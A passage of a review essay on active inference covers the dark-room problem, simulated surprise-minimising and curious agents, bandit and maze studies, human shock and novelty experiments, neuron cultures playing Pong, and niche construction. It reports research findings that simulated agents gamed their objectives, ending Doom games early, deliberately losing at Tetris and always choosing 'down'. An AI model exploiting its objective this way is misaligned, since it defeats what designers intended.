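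Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have been discussing different theories. Klein's objections apply to what they call *optimistic* predictive processing, in which predictions that resist revision produce action. In *preference* predictive processing, which began with the 2015 paper on epistemic value, the agent ranks policies by expected free energy. A standard program stores its knowledge of the world in two tables and its preferred outcomes in a third, and updates them separately. In their example, an agent that prefers to see red lives where everything is blue. It learns to predict blue everywhere but still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent's preferences function as desires, since they guide its choices and do not change to fit what it sees.

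Friston and two co-authors wrote in their 2022 textbook that such a preference becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for a probability distribution, and that whether a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on what it does in the program. I find this persuasive. It means that an agent that minimizes G can leave a dark room simply because it wants something else, even though it knows the room will stay dark. But it also means giving up the claim that made the theory striking, that prediction alone can explain why anyone does anything.

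### Several problems, or a mistake about models

Sims divides the dark-room problem into three questions: why agents do not avoid stimulation altogether; why they play, explore and exploit opportunities rather than merely avoid starvation; and whether the theory still has empirical content once it has answered the first two. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already separated staying out of the dark room from actively seeking novelty, and the table supports this distinction. Curiosity makes the agent leave the room but doesn't keep it out, whereas a preference for light keeps it out indefinitely without making it curious.

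Sims also shows that the available answers depend on how much the theory claims to explain. If prediction explains only some of what brains do, a separate reward-seeking process can lead the animal to food and the problem disappears, but the theory loses much of its appeal, which was to unify perception and action. If prediction explains everything brains do, the theorist can say that hunger departs from the bodily sensations the brain predicts, but then has to explain where those predictions came from. If the theory covers all living things, evolution could supply the predictions, but the worry about triviality is then strongest, because evolution also counts as minimizing surprise.

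Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox comes mainly from cognitive science's long-standing assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent with an accurate model of a dark room would predict darkness and observe it. If its model instead served to guide action, the agent could predict something false and act until the prediction came true.

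This diagnosis fits agents that use one distribution for both prediction and motivation, since such an agent has to be wrong about its surroundings to change them. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept much the same drawback when they recommend optimism. But an agent with separate preferences doesn't need to be wrong. In the two-room example, the agent predicts exactly what it will see in each room, and whether it leaves depends on how it scores those predictions.

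### What a thought experiment can settle

A thought experiment can test a general claim about an objective, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. An agent with flat preferences leaves the dark room to look at the object, so not every agent that minimizes expected free energy will hide. An agent with a strong preference for darkness uses the same formula and stays, so minimizing expected free energy does not always get agents out of the room. Observing animals could not change either result. But the example cannot show what any real animal prefers, because the agents' preferences are stipulated.

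Seth and colleagues say that the free energy principle is a framework for producing hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone accept that this may be so, but ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. Van de Cruys and colleagues go further, claiming that once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the rest of its behavior must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. That would be a real test if researchers specified the expectations before seeing the behavior they were meant to explain.

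We could use the two rooms to do this. Suppose an animal already knows where the object is and still chooses the dark room 55 percent of the time. If it chooses with probability proportional to exp(−G), it prefers "dark" to each lit sight by a factor of about 1.2. If we then hide the object on a random side, we can predict that the animal will choose the lit room 54 percent of the time. If it is already 90 percent sure of the side, the prediction is 49 percent. If the animal instead chose the dark room 55 percent of the time in all three conditions, that would count against the model. Researchers could not adjust the preferences to make the model fit, because they would already have measured them.

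## Simulated agents that explore or stay put

We can work out what the agent does in the two-room example with a few lines of arithmetic. A simulated agent has to learn from experience in a world with too many states to list, and it may find ways to score well that its designer did not foresee. The simplest simulated agents only minimize surprise and get no reward for information.

### Agents that seek the familiar

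In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents only to stay in familiar states. During a game, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has met so far. Its reward for each new state is the logarithm of that state's probability, so familiar states earn more reward. The agent's own history takes the place of prior preferences supplied by the designer. The agent also receives the current distribution as an input, so it can learn to act now in ways that make later states more familiar.

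One of the games was a small version of Tetris, with a 40-square board and three-square pieces. The distribution treats each square separately. If each square is empty 95 percent of the time, the average surprisal of the board is about 11.5 bits, compared with 40 bits if each is full half the time. Pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, so clearing rows is a good way to keep the board predictable. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly, as well as one trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*, the agent learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied heaps of blocks in Tetris, and a humanoid rewarded the same way jumped off the cliff.

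Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they are unstable: disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. In a static world, an agent can keep surprise low by standing still. They compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, the surprise minimizer lowered entropy by 11.9 and a novelty seeker raised it by 1.5. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the minimizer lowered it by only 2.9 and the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2. An agent therefore has more disorder to remove in Tetris and more to find in *Berzerk*.

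Even in unstable worlds, the agents found the equivalent of a dark room. In *Doom*, they learned to end the game as soon as possible, because a new game returned them to a familiar starting state. In *Tetris*, they quickly piled the pieces into a single tower and lost. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues made the *Doom* agents invulnerable during training and let a lost *Tetris* game continue with an empty board. The agents' good play therefore depended on the programmers removing an easier way to avoid surprise.

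Another game is relevant to Seth and colleagues' argument that an agent will accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. Enemies chase the agent through a haunted house until it reaches a safe room, and the doors on the way are in different places each time. Searching for the doors is surprising, but the safe room is calm, so searching gives the least surprise over the whole game. The agent learned to reach the room only when Berseth and colleagues added a separate bonus for visiting new places, because without it the agent explored too little. An agent that learns by minimizing long-term surprise may therefore fail to discover that exploring is the best policy, even when it is.

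Berseth and colleagues also tried starting the distribution from examples instead of leaving it empty, and the examples worked as prior preferences. When they gave the Tetris agent a picture of a checkerboard, it arranged its blocks in a similar pattern.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) looked for a single agent that could cope with both calm and unstable worlds. They compared a surprise minimizer like the one above with a surprise maximizer, which has the same reward with the sign reversed. Their adaptive agent chooses one of the two rewards before each game.

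The adaptive agent treats this choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, which involves learning by trial and error which of several options works best. It scores each option by the percentage difference between the entropy of the states it visited and that of the states visited by an agent acting at random. Increases and decreases both count, so the agent learns to favor whichever reward gives it more influence over how orderly its world is.

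| World | Surprise minimizer | Surprise maximizer | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze where nothing else moves | Stands still | Reaches the goal | Maximizes surprise and reaches the goal |
| Large map with wandering butterflies | Catches them | Avoids them | Minimizes surprise and catches more than half |
| Small map with butterflies | Catches most of them | Avoids them | Maximizes surprise and avoids them |
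| Tetris | Survives | Does not solve the game | Minimizes surprise and survives |

The minimizer catches butterflies because each catch removes something that moves unpredictably. But on the small map, even an agent acting at random catches most of them. Catching the rest changes the entropy about as much as avoiding them all, and the adaptive agent ended up avoiding them. It did the same on a large map crowded with butterflies. These results contradict Hugessen and colleagues' conclusion that the agent earned high scores in all the worlds they designed for the purpose.

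They also tested the agent on simplified Atari games, which they had not designed to be calm or unstable. It matched an agent trained on the game's score in *Freeway* and did similarly well in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, agents trained on the score produced about the same entropy as random play, so learning to control entropy helped little.

Neither of the two rewards is epistemic value. The surprise maximizer earns reward for any improbable state, so it could watch television static forever without learning anything, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The signal for switching between the rewards measures the agent's influence over its world, which makes it more like empowerment than free energy.

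### Three objectives in one maze

Sajid and colleagues gave three simulated mice the same maze and the same generative model, so that only their objectives differed. Each mouse starts at the center of a T-shaped maze, with cheese in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the lower arm that shows which. It has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. Its preferences give the cheese a value of 6 nats, the wrong arm −6 and everything else zero. After 50 trials, the mice had behaved as follows:

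- The mouse that minimized expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese in every trial.
- The mouse that maximized information gain went to the cue, then stayed there or returned to the center. It had nothing more to learn and no interest in cheese.
- The mouse that maximized expected utility was as likely to wait at the center as to visit the cue. If it happened to see the cue, it went to the correct arm. Otherwise its second move was a guess.

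The third mouse assigned no extra value to visiting the cue because it scored fixed sequences of moves, the same limitation as in the lever game. An arm gives the outcome that the cue indicates 98 percent of the time, so a mouse that could plan to choose an arm based on the cue would expect 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 nats, compared with zero for guessing or waiting. It would therefore visit the cue for the cheese alone.

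The mice also could not learn from one trial to the next. The cheese was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials. Sajid and colleagues scored the mice 5 for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for missing it, but this score did not affect the mice's decisions. Ignoring the 2 percent of unlucky outcomes, a mouse that always visited the cue would score 250, and one that always ran left would score 420. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their mouse kept returning to the cue because they had not equipped it to learn that the cheese tends to stay in the same place.

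### Slot machines

Bandit problems remove planning from the comparison, because a player's choice doesn't affect which options are available next. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) tested active inference against two leading algorithms. The Bayesian upper confidence bound picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, with the degree of optimism increasing as the game goes on. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff at random for each option, replaces any draw below the option's current estimate with that estimate, and picks the option with the highest value. All the algorithms learned from results in the same way and differed only in how they chose.

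For slot machines that either pay or don't, expected free energy reduces approximately to a simple rule. The player chooses the machine with the highest score:

score = 2λμ + 1/(2ν)

Here μ is the estimated chance that the machine pays, λ is how strongly the player prefers winning, and ν is two plus the number of times the player has tried the machine. The second term is the novelty of one more try and acts as an information bonus.

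In the first set of tests, the payoffs never changed. Each test had between 10 and 80 machines. All but one paid half the time, and the best one paid 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often. Averaged over 1,000 simulated players, active inference led at first but later fell behind. With 10 machines, it was ahead only for about the first 10,000 tries. Some players had settled on a wrong machine and stayed with it.

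An unlucky start can make the player abandon the best machine for good. Suppose λ is 0.1, the value used in these tests, and a machine with a long record has paid half the time. Its score is just over 0.10. The best machine pays 60 percent of the time, but after an unlucky start its estimate is 40 percent when ν reaches 25. Its score is then 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, slightly below its rival's, so the player stops using it. Its information bonus depends only on how often the player has tried it, so the bonus doesn't grow while the machine is unused. A player using the upper confidence bound becomes more optimistic about neglected machines over time and would eventually try it again. Marković and colleagues tried reducing λ during the game and letting the player learn λ, but neither gave the long-run performance they wanted.

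Active inference did better when the best machine changed at random, on average once every 25 to 200 tries. It beat both rivals in every setting where the best machine kept the same advantage, although its lead was smaller in harder problems. All the players partly discounted their old evidence when a result suggested that the payoffs had changed. This lowers ν and restores the information bonus, making the active inference player more likely to try neglected machines again. When all the payoffs changed at each switch, active inference's lead grew with difficulty. In the easiest of these problems, with 10 machines and rare changes, the upper confidence bound beat the approximate rule and tied with an exact calculation of expected free energy.

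The comparison somewhat favors active inference, because Marković and colleagues tuned λ on the same kinds of problem, choosing 0.1 for fixed payoffs and 0.5 for changing ones. Neither rival has an equivalent setting for the strength of its preferences.

### When the estimate of information goes wrong

A program can calculate epistemic value exactly, or almost exactly, for a small maze or a row of slot machines. An agent that learns from complex data usually has to estimate it with neural networks. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt that included information gain about both hidden states and the network's parameters. It reported that the agent learned control tasks from about a tenth of the data that strong competing methods needed. But those methods did not build a model of the world, so the improvement could have come from having a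 model rather than from seeking information.

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built an agent one component at a time to see which parts worked. The agent had to move squares to the bottom left corner of an image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. Over 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement learner collected a total reward of about 50,000, while random play ended at about −7,000. Their agent could also solve the task when it pursued only reward. When it minimized expected free energy, it almost always chose "down", whatever the shape. In another test, the agent's reward fell sharply when the researchers added 1 percent of the information term after 200,000 steps of pursuing only reward.

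The cause was the way the program estimated information. After each action, one network predicted the new hidden state and another inferred it from the new image. The program treated the divergence between the two as a penalty. An informative image makes this divergence large, so the agent was penalized for learning. By always choosing "down", it became expert at predicting the effect of that action, which kept the penalty small. "Down" also had the highest average reward of any repeated action, zero, because an agent lost a point if it failed to reach the bottom of the image in time.

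This estimate averages over predicted states as if they were independent of the observation, a mistake that Millidge and colleagues had found in attempts to derive expected free energy. In the valve example, at even odds, the 90 percent sensor should lower expected free energy by 0.531 bits. With the mistaken average, it raises expected free energy by 0.737 bits, while the stuck and random sensors leave it unchanged, so the agent would avoid the only sensor that works.

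Champion and colleagues also tried other versions of the term. One rewarded the fall in entropy between the predicted state and the inferred one, which is close to Lindley's criterion and has the correct sign. The calculations for that agent broke down during training. The experiment is good evidence against one way of estimating epistemic value, but it doesn't show how an agent with a sound estimate would have performed. The published version, *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024), still calls the right formulation an open question.

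Using small tables of probabilities instead of neural networks, Champion and colleagues found another problem. If the agent uses one prior to predict an observation and a different one to interpret it, the calculated epistemic value can fall even as the gap between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation grows.

In the valve example, the calculated value can even be negative. Suppose the agent predicts even odds but interprets the reading as if it had been 99 percent sure that the valve was open. The formula then gives −1.11 bits, although true epistemic value is never below zero. Any option for which the agent uses the same prior to predict and to interpret scores at least zero, so even an uninformative option would score higher than the working sensor.

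An accurate calculation may not lead to exploration either. Corva notes that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, all actions are equally informative, as they were for the agent on a line. Exploration can return if the noise depends on the state, or if the agent's action multiplies the state instead of adding to it.

According to *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), most active inference agents with learned neural models avoid the calculation by training a network to choose actions, dropping the information terms or searching over a limited set of actions. Another option is to train several copies of the model and use the disagreement between their predictions as a rough measure of what the agent doesn't know, as in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026). This works only if the copies disagree where the agent is ignorant, and copies trained on the same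 data can share a mistake. The paper is mainly about how a model can also lose task-relevant information when it imagines the future without new observations. The agent may then fail to value information about something missing from its imagined futures.

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. This result is for the method as a whole and does not show that the information term contributed. A better test is to run the same model and planner with and without that term, as *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* does.

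### Same behavior, different objectives

A simulation can prove that an objective is enough to produce a behavior in a particular world. The Tetris agent is a counterexample to the general claim that a surprise minimizer will do nothing. But an agent trained on the game's penalty plays just as well, so we can't tell from good play alone which objective produced it.

A simulation also cannot show that its world resembles ours. Berseth and colleagues argue that real environments are so unstable that an agent minimizing surprise has to keep acting. That may be true in a forest, but many animals could avoid most of that instability by staying in a burrow, even though they would eventually starve there.

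## Experiments with people, animals and cultured neurons

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal built something close to a dark room and paid students $20 a day to stay in it. The students lay on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes translucent goggles through which they saw only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves that dulled their sense of touch. Macmillan's *Sensory Deprivation* illustrates a setup in which a fan and an air conditioner masked other sounds, and the students got up only for meals and the bathroom. According to Canada's History, at a secret 1951 meeting about brainwashing, the psychologist Donald Hebb had offered to study isolation.

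The students mostly slept at first, but they also hallucinated, reasoned less well and could not tolerate the cubicle for long (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954). In a study by Potter (1970), people also slept far more than usual at first, but their sleep returned to normal by about the fourth day.

The simplest version of surprise avoidance predicts that the students would have stayed, since they were fed, their surroundings hardly changed, and leaving cost them money. But they wanted to get out of the cubicle, which was a rough version of Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. This fits Friston's main reply, that people "expect" varied surroundings in the sense of preferring them. Curiosity explains this less well, because the students were returning to a world they already knew, although even familiar surroundings offer some new information.

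The experiment does not separate monotony from the discomfort of goggles, gloves and confinement. The hallucinations also make it hard to say how surprising the students found the cubicle, since their experience could change while the glow stayed the same.

### Choosing an electric shock

In 2014, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left 55 undergraduates alone for 15 minutes to think. The only other thing the students could do was press a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had already felt the shock, and 42 had said they would pay to avoid it. Even so, 25 pressed the button, including 18 of those 42. Most of the 25 pressed it once or twice, but one did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people find it so hard to entertain themselves by thinking that some prefer an unpleasant distraction.

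In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The students who would have paid to avoid the shock rated it 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so they found it only slightly unpleasant. Of the 18 who pressed the button anyway, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, but the data had surprised them.

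In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 254 people, many of them students, to find out why people shock themselves. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, then made it 30 percent stronger.

- In the first experiment, 70 people could choose a mild, familiar, strong or random shock, and 62 of them shocked themselves.
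- In the second, 59 people felt every kind of shock beforehand, and 47 of them shocked themselves.
- In the third, one of the buttons did nothing. Of 34 people, 30 still shocked themselves, although the harmless button would have given them something to do.
- In the fourth, prompts for pleasant or unpleasant thoughts made no clear difference to how many people shocked themselves.

Eder and colleagues argue that the preview in the second experiment satisfied some of people's curiosity, because the share who shocked themselves fell from 89 to 80 percent. They report this fall as statistically significant, but their figure matches a calculation that treats the 89 percent as exact. A test that allows for chance variation in both groups gives a one-sided p-value of at least 0.08, which is weak evidence of a fall. The median number of shocks per person also rose, from 10 to 22.

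The timing of the presses is better evidence for curiosity, since people in the third and fourth experiments pressed most in the first few minutes. The novelty term in expected free energy (G), which shrinks with repetition, would produce this pattern. But one person in the second experiment pressed 605 times and can't have been learning much about shocks by the end. In the first two experiments, people who shocked themselves more also tended to find the session more exciting. Curiosity may therefore explain the first few presses, while a preference for stimulation may explain many of the later ones. Optimism explains little, because Wilson's students knew what the shock felt like and most said they would pay to avoid it.

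### Information that people cannot use

Eder and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that isolates curiosity better. People with spare time could click prank pens. Some pens always gave a shock, some never did, and others might do either. People clicked the uncertain pens most, although all they gained was finding out whether those pens gave a shock. They also clicked the pens certain to shock them, but much less often.

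Other results fit epistemic value less well. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) gave people choices in which whether an option looked familiar had nothing to do with its outcome. People still favored unfamiliar options. An agent that correctly calculated how much it would learn about the outcomes would give an option no bonus for looking unfamiliar. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that the brain uses novelty as a rough substitute for uncertainty, and call the resulting choices irrational.

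*The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* (2024) starts from two earlier studies in which people chose novel options but avoided uncertain ones. Other things being equal, an agent that minimizes G should favor uncertain options too. A theorist could give the agent a preference for certainty, but information gain alone would not explain the result.

### Expected free energy against its rivals

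In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted expected free energy directly to people's choices. Twenty-five participants collected imaginary apples, which earned them real money, over 120 trials. One path always gave 6 apples. The other path gave 0 to 12, usually many in one context and few in the other, and the context changed at random. On some trials, participants could first give a forest ranger one apple to learn the context.

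The active inference model had five parameters, including separate weights for apples, for information about the current context and for information about how rewarding the path was in each context. It fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models, even after a penalty for its additional parameters. Those models had two and three parameters, none of which was a bonus for information.

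Participants usually paid the ranger, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of exploration. But a good planner who cared only about apples would also have paid. The uncertain path gave an average of 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. If the contexts are equally common, someone who knows these averages and asks can expect 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. Without asking, they can expect 6 on either path.

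The journal published an earlier version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, with its reviews. One reviewer doubted that beating a simple reinforcement learner was strong evidence for active inference, and asked for more models to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues added a second comparison model and showed that they could tell the three models apart in simulated data. They accepted that someone could design a reinforcement learning model with a similar exploration strategy.

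*Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* (2025) uses a simple rule that would make a suitable rival. A person choosing between options A and B compares their average payoffs so far and adds a bonus for the option with fewer earlier samples:

probability of choosing A = σ( [μ(A) − μ(B) + α · I(A)] / T )

Here μ is the average payoff, and I(A) is 1 if A has fewer samples than B, −1 if it has more and 0 if they have the same number. α sets the size of the bonus, T sets how random the choice is, and σ converts the result into a probability.

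The slot-machine rule that approximates G is nearly the same, except that its bonus shrinks from 0.167 after one try to 0.042 after ten. The simple bonus depends only on which option has fewer samples. An experiment can therefore separate the two rules only if the number of earlier tries varies enough. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a simple information bonus in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether active inference predicts human choices better than one. Even quite different models can be hard to tell apart. In simulations in *Active inference*, a Bayesian reinforcement learner and an active inference agent sought information similarly once the researchers removed the reward.

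Zhang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and estimated where in the brain it came from. Expected free energy was tracked by activity in the frontal pole when participants decided whether to ask the ranger, and by activity in the middle frontal gyrus when they chose a path. However, expected free energy includes the value of the apples, so these signals might track reward, or a quantity from another model that predicts similar choices. The estimated locations also changed when Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and they told reviewers that these results were "somewhat unstable".

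### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, tested whether living neurons avoid surprise (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips that could stimulate the cells and record their activity. Eight electrodes signaled the position of the ball in a game like *Pong*, and activity in other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the chip gave all the cells the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, it gave them random pulses for four seconds, and the ball started again in a random direction.

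The cells received no conventional reward for hitting the ball. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to avoid missing the ball, because each miss led to random stimulation.

The first experiment had 399 sessions. Cultures of both kinds kept the ball in play longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Performance did not improve on chips without cells, in cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. The human cells began worse than most of the controls but ended better than all of them. The 239 sessions in which neurons received the full game came from only 20 cultures, so they provide less evidence than 239 independent sessions would.

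In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what happened after a miss. Cultures that received random pulses improved, but those whose ball bounced and carried on did not. A third group received no stimulation after a miss until the ball started again in a random direction. These cultures did not improve significantly over time, but in the last 15 minutes they did better than those whose ball carried on.

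For a culture, silence is the nearest thing to a dark room. If the cells had minimized surprise only from one moment to the next, they could have learned to miss the ball, because each miss brought a few seconds of silence. Kagan and colleagues suggest that missing was still the less predictable option, because the ball's path afterwards was unpredictable. This resembles Seth and colleagues' argument that agents minimize surprise over a longer period.

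Their measurements complicate this explanation. They used the entropy of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. It rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence, even though silence led to less learning. They call the results supportive but "not conclusive", and say future work should include a generative model of what the cells predict.

The two kinds of feedback differed in rate and duration as well as predictability. The burst after a hit delivered 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, while the random stimulation after a miss delivered 5 pulses a second for four seconds. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the fast burst may have strengthened the connections behind a successful move, and that the random pulses may have disrupted those behind a miss. In that case the cultures could have improved without predicting anything. A stricter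 control would give some cultures the same pulses after a miss, but in a fixed order.

The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session and did not improve robustly from day to day. The "sentience" in the title means only that the cells respond to sensory impressions and adapt, not that they feel anything. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the same system with deep reinforcement learning. Its mouse cells came from work under the same ethics approval as the 2022 experiments, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

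### Measuring preferences separately

Zhang and colleagues point out that, by the complete class theorem, any behavior is ideal for a Bayesian agent with suitable priors. They see this as a strength, because the fitted priors describe how one person differs from another. The theorem also means that a good fit is not enough to support the theory, which is what the dark-room critics object to about free priors.

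Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, argue that the framework is closely tied to experiment because it generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. Behavioral experiments can also test it if researchers measure preferences separately, as in the two-room proposal. Wilson and colleagues did this by asking students, before giving them the button, what they would pay to avoid the shock, although the payment was hypothetical.

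Zhang and colleagues' data can't confirm that people weight information and preferences equally, as G does, because the value of an apple in nats can only be inferred from the participants' choices. The ranger task could provide a stronger test by comparing the weights people give to the two kinds of information. Both are measured in nats, so G predicts that the weights will be equal, however much people like apples.

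Researchers could also offer the ranger's help on trials where the participant has to take the safe path, so that no later decision depends on it. The help would still provide 0.69 nats of information about the context, so someone who minimized G would usually give up an apple for it if they valued the apple at much less than 0.69 nats. The researchers could estimate that value beforehand from the ordinary trials.

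## Niche construction: theory and simulations

The people who paid the forest ranger could learn which context they were in but could not stop it from changing. Outside the laboratory, organisms often change their surroundings as well as learn about them. Earthworms alter the structure and chemistry of their soil, so worms born in long-inhabited soil face different selection pressures from worms in new ground. Biologists call this *niche construction*.

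They distinguish two forms. *Selective* niche construction changes which inherited traits are useful, as the worms' activity does. *Developmental* niche construction changes the conditions in which individuals grow up and learn. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a "desire path". People late for work cut a corner of the park, the grass wears down, and the worn strip attracts more walkers, who wear it down further.

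Biologists disagree about how much niche construction matters to evolution. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) describes the main criticisms. Critics accept that organisms change their environments, but they treat these changes like random ones, such as those a volcano causes. Natural selection systematically keeps traits that help organisms reproduce, whereas a constructed environment can help or harm its builders. Richard Dawkins accepts that a good dam can favor the genes of the beavers that built it, but considers the dam's effects on other species mere by-products.

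### Changing the model or the world

In active inference, an agent can improve the fit between its generative model and the generative process by updating the model (learning) or by changing the process (niche construction). Suppose an agent's model gives a 90 percent chance that a gate is open, but the gate is open only a quarter of the time. The agent's average surprisal is 1.75 nats. If the agent learns the true frequency, this falls to 0.56, the entropy of the gate itself. If it keeps its model and props the gate open, average surprisal falls to 0.11. Learning cannot reduce average surprisal below the entropy of the world, which niche construction can lower.

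Bruineberg and colleagues place learning and niche construction at two ends of a range. An adaptable agent in a rigid world can only learn, while a rigid agent in a malleable world can only change the world to fit itself. In between, agent and world both change, and free energy settles at a minimum that depends on both.

Constant and colleagues make the stronger claim that the environment also models the organism. They start from the *Markov blanket*, the set of states through which the inside and outside of a system affect each other. An animal's blanket consists of its senses, through which the world affects it, and its actions, through which it affects the world. The definition is symmetrical, so we can swap the labels "inside" and "outside". The animal's actions then become the environment's sensations, and the same mathematics describes an environment that minimizes its own free energy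 by inferring the animal.

They then argue that both free energies are at a minimum when the two sides are synchronized. They prove this only for the simplest case, in which the animal's internal states exactly mirror the states outside, and extend it informally to looser kinds of synchrony. In the simplest case, the animal's beliefs are correct, so the divergence term in its free energy disappears and only the surprisal remains. The surprisal isn't necessarily low. For example, a mouse could track a hawk perfectly and still be in a situation that is very improbable for a living mouse.

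This is illustrated by a simulation of two songbirds that have the same generative model and alternately sing and listen for two seconds. Their songs synchronize if the birds can hear each other and drift apart otherwise. When one bird has more precise beliefs about the song, the other learns from it. Constant and colleagues expect organisms and niches to behave the same way. An environment that changes easily comes to match an organism with precise beliefs, but if the environment is hard to change, the organism learns to match it instead.

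But each bird's environment is another bird, which, unlike a lawn, has its own model. *The Problem of Meaning* says that two coupled pendulums can be described as inferring each other's states, but that "this is only a description". It distinguishes such systems from those that choose actions by their expected free energy. A person crossing the park might choose actions this way, but the grass does not.

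### Tools, culture and Fabry's criticism

Constant and colleagues' main example from nature is the bearded capuchin monkeys of the Boa Vista forest in Brazil, which crack palm nuts with stones. Adults leave behind shells, hammer stones and an oily residue. These traces can last for years and attract young monkeys to places where they can practice, so each generation helps the next learn a difficult skill. In active inference terms, the traces have epistemic value because they show where there is something worth learning. This is an interpretation of other researchers' field observations, and nobody measured the monkeys' free energy. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that realistic empirical tests of the approach have yet to be done.

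Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, apply the idea to human tools and culture. They distinguish *offloading*, in which a person uses the environment to save mental effort, such as by leaving a note on the front door about buying milk, from *uploading*, in which the environment takes over a whole function that others can then share, as when people store phone numbers in smartphones instead of memorizing them. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* adds that people can inherit the concept of a canoe, much as beavers inherit the remains of a dam and rebuild it.

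*Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) simulates agents that create new observations for one another and adopt some of their neighbors' creations. The agents form groups with similar beliefs, and these groups match the clusters in the network that connects the agents. The simulation shows that a shared culture can emerge from these rules, though the designers supplied the clustered network.

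Fabry (2021), in *Limiting the explanatory scope of extended active inference*, argues that extended active inference explains less than its proponents suppose. Fabry holds that selective niche construction, developmental niche construction and the coordination of an organism with its niche involve different patterns of cause and effect. In Fabry's view, extended active inference may explain coordination but does not adequately capture either kind of niche construction.

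To explain how earthworms came to face new selection pressures, a biologist needs to know which traits vary, how worms inherit them and how those traits affect the number of offspring. Free energy measures how well a worm's model fits what it senses, so it could be low in a worm that leaves no descendants.

Constant and colleagues' 2018 paper partly answers this by treating natural selection as a slow kind of inference that retains the organisms whose built-in expectations best suit their environment. Because organisms act on these expectations, their changes to the environment are not random and should, on average, improve the fit. This answers the comparison with volcanoes but does not show that the changes help organisms reproduce. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (2023), simulated populations whose environment had only one niche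 failed to coordinate their niche construction and went extinct. Constant and colleagues say that their approach has so far covered only positive feedback, and the 2020 paper excludes harmful products such as feces from its definition of the cognitive niche.

That paper also calls its concept of a niche "a sort of hybrid" of the selective, developmental and cognitive kinds, and does not analyse their differences in detail. Fabry objects that these differences determine what the account can explain. Haddad (2024), in *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation*, suggests narrowing such disputes by stating the timescale and level of detail of each explanation. A defender could then limit the account to explaining how an organism and its surroundings adjust to each other during the organism's life, which is close to what Fabry allows.

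### A path across a grid

Bruineberg and colleagues' simulation is about this shorter timescale. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of an 8 × 8 grid and prefers to reach the top left corner without stepping on closed squares. It always knows where it is, but it can see only whether its current square is open or closed. In each trial it makes 16 moves. It can go up, down, left or right, or stay put, and it plans only one move ahead.

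Because the agent can't plan a whole route, its preferences have to guide it. Before each move, the program recalculates these preferences to favor squares that the agent can reach and from which it can easily reach the target. The program gives a penalty of 32 nats to squares it classifies as hard to reach.

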